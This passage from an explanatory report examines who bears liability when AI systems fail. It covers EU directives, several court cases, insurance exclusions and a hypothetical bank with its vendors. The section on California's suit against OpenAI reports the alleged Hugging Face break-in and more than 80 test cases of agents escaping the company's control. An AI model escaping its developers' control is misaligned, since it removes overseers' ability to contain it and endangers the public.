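- If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

These rules are stronger against a company that hides its logs than against one that never kept any. A patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and can usually sue up to ten years after the product went on the market, but the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is only six months. If B deleted its verdicts after six months, it would have nothing to disclose and might not have broken any rule. The patient would then have to rely on the presumption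 for excessively difficult cases.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write them into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June. Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden had published drafts. Ireland said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Delays matter because people generally can't sue a private company under a directive until their country makes it law.

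Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) predicts that the old and new rules will run side by side for a time. An AI product may move to the new rules sooner than a product that is rarely updated, because a substantial update counts as a new product.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Liability for financial losses like the €100,000 therefore still depends mainly on each country's law.

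### The deployer: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's staff later refused to give him one. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. The tribunal awarded damages of $650.88 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

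Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). In the decision, which Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* covers, the tribunal also drew an adverse inference because Air Canada hadn't filed its contract terms or evidence about its fares. That is, it assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline.

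The decision doesn't bind other courts. It concerned only what the airline owed its customer, so it doesn't help the bank recover money from a vendor.

Some legislatures have since barred the defence that an AI acted by itself. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. California's broader AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or blame another company. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Laws that only remove the autonomy defence would not help a customer whose claim fails because B has no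 log.

### The vendor: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and every one rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main federal claims continue. She held that a vendor may be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has given it a traditional employer's task, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the task.

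Judge Lin worried about a gap in liability. She imagined a vendor that secretly designed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and without agency liability it appeared that nobody would be. Her reasoning depends on the wording of American discrimination laws, so it wouldn't automatically make B the bank's agent in a fraud case.

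Mobley had little evidence of what happened inside the software. One of his better clues was that he applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later, which suggests that no person read his application.

The case now depends heavily on such evidence. In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. To belong to the group, they must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday argues that the overwhelming majority have no evidence of this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Each employer chooses which features to switch on, so a log linking each application to the features that processed it would settle much of the dispute.

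Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used the disputed features and nearly 500 that didn't. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people mostly join such a lawsuit after being turned down. The parties would need to compare acceptance rates for all applicants, including those hired.

No court has decided whether Workday discriminated. In June 2026, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court allowed most of the disputed claims to continue, including California claims by people who live outside the state. *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that the judge refused an immediate appeal on the age claims. A hearing on whether the applicants can sue as a group is due on 9 March 2027.

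### The component supplier: *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a service offering chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims continue. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that the court allowed product liability claims based on alleged defects in the app's design.

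The court also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* says the court relied on allegations that Google had invented and first built the underlying model and had helped integrate its models into the app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denies creating, designing or managing the app or any component of it.

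At that stage the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so it decided only that the claim was possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, including in Florida. A trial in those cases is therefore unlikely to decide how much a model's supplier must contribute to a harmful product before the supplier becomes liable. That question matters to Developer A, which is in a similar position at the bank.

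### The state: California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI let the evaluation continue after the June alert, and its own account of that alert could support the state's argument.

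The state alleges a public nuisance and unfair business practices. It wants the court to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. A court can grant much of this without determining what each victim lost, so the state avoids some of the problems a private victim would have in proving causation.

According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the detailed reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The state alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the violations, which implies that those reports aren't enough.

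IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation. The state alleges that OpenAI reported more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so any orders to change practices and surrender profits could matter far more. No court has ruled on the claims.

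### When the vendor can't pay

Winning a case is worth little if the losing company can't pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It listed assets and debts of $50 million to $100 million each, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Character.ai plans to sell its app to a new company, Smirks and Pangs, for $24.7 million and a technology licence to Disney for $20 million. The combined $44.7 million would cover at most 89% of the company's debts if they were $50 million, or 45% if they were $100 million, before legal fees and further losses. People with unresolved injury claims are usually paid after lenders whose loans are secured on the company's property.

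Neither sale is final. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that state attorneys general asked on 3 December for the hearing on the sales to be delayed by a week. They have also opposed the sale of users' data, including children's chats. Those chats need protection, but families who are still suing may need some of them as evidence. The bank may likewise need B's records as evidence, and it has reason to keep its own copy because a bankrupt vendor may stop paying for the servers that hold them.

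National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* explains that a state may still be able to get an order stopping a bankrupt company's unlawful conduct, even if it can't collect money from the company. Future users could therefore be better protected even though past victims get little. The claim against Google in *Garcia* shows why joint liability matters, because a family could have collected from Google even if Character.AI had nothing left. If nobody can pay, the EU directive lets countries set up compensation schemes but doesn't require them to.

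### What insurers will cover

The bank could require B to carry insurance, but many policies may not cover AI failures. In January 2026, an organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that these exclusions remove cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims from general liability policies. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

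An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG told a regulator it had no plans to implement its exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. These exclusions matter more to the patient with the wrong dose than to the bank, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, not stolen money.

The larger uncertainty is in policies that don't mention AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are in such policies, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Marsh, another broker, opposes excluding AI because it expects exclusions to cause more uncertainty and disputes.

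Specialist AI insurance exists, but cover is limited. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely errors are before they sell a policy, which serves as a kind of audit. Insurance also gives B a financial reason to improve its guard. An insurer that expected to pay €1 million a year for missed frauds at a 10% miss rate would expect to pay €3 million at 30%, and would charge accordingly.

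The bank should check what B's insurance policy covers. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover only a model named in advance and used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. If B's policy names guard 4.2 and B installs 4.3 the next month, the new version may not be covered.

Insurers also worry about losses that share a common cause. AI Central reports an Aon executive's view that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company. A fault in a widely used model is harder to insure because it could cause thousands of claims at once. On a smaller scale, one bad update to B's guard could lead every bank that uses it to claim in the same week.

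### Who should carry the loss

One argument is that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose B could avoid €50,000 of expected losses by spending €5,000 on a retest, while the bank would have to spend €80,000 on extra clerks to do the same. Making B liable gives it a good reason to run the retest. If only the bank is liable, it won't hire the clerks, and it may not know enough to pay B for a retest. The App Association, which represents small software companies, similarly wants responsibility to depend on each company's knowledge and ability to reduce the risk.

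But that could give cautious companies a reason to look for fewer problems. A company that reports a weakness creates evidence that it knew about the danger, and California is now using incidents that OpenAI itself reported. David Sacks has suggested that an insurer could sometimes use an internal safety report to deny cover to a company's directors. Courts can reduce this incentive by asking what a company would have learned from reasonable tests, so that B gains nothing by not testing. Regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that report problems promptly, as the American aviation regulator does for unintentional violations.

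Another approach is to make a company pay when it has failed to keep evidence. This would take away the €40,000 that B saves by having no records. But companies may then write their records mainly to defend themselves. Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026) promotes a model, developed with a law firm, that separates routine safety records from investigations that lawyers direct after serious incidents. This may be good legal advice, but it could prevent the customer and the other vendors from reading the most careful analysis of a failure.

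The penalty for missing evidence should therefore apply mainly to facts that software records automatically, such as the guard's version, threshold, score and decision. Those are much harder to slant than a written account. A server fire could destroy an honest company's logs, so B should still be able to rebut the presumption, for example by rerunning the invoice through a saved copy of the guard.

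Joint liability protects customers when records are missing or a vendor is bankrupt, but it could ruin a small firm. If C has five employees, a €100,000 bill might close it before it recovers anything from the others, even though its own share is only €20,000. A, the richest company, might face most of the claims despite having the smallest share, and could respond by refusing to supply small integrators. The EU directive allows a company that uses a small software maker's component to agree not to seek repayment from that maker, but an injured person can still sue the maker directly.

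Lawmakers can combine these approaches, because the customer's claim is separate from the division among the companies. The customer could collect €100,000 from the bank, which chose the vendors and can probably afford to wait for repayment. The bank could then recover from each vendor according to what that vendor could have prevented, with a presumption against any company that lacks the agreed records. If B had no log and couldn't rebut the presumption, it would owe the bank €40,000, and the bank would end up paying €30,000 instead of €70,000. Before signing the contract, the bank should check that B would have enough money or insurance to pay.
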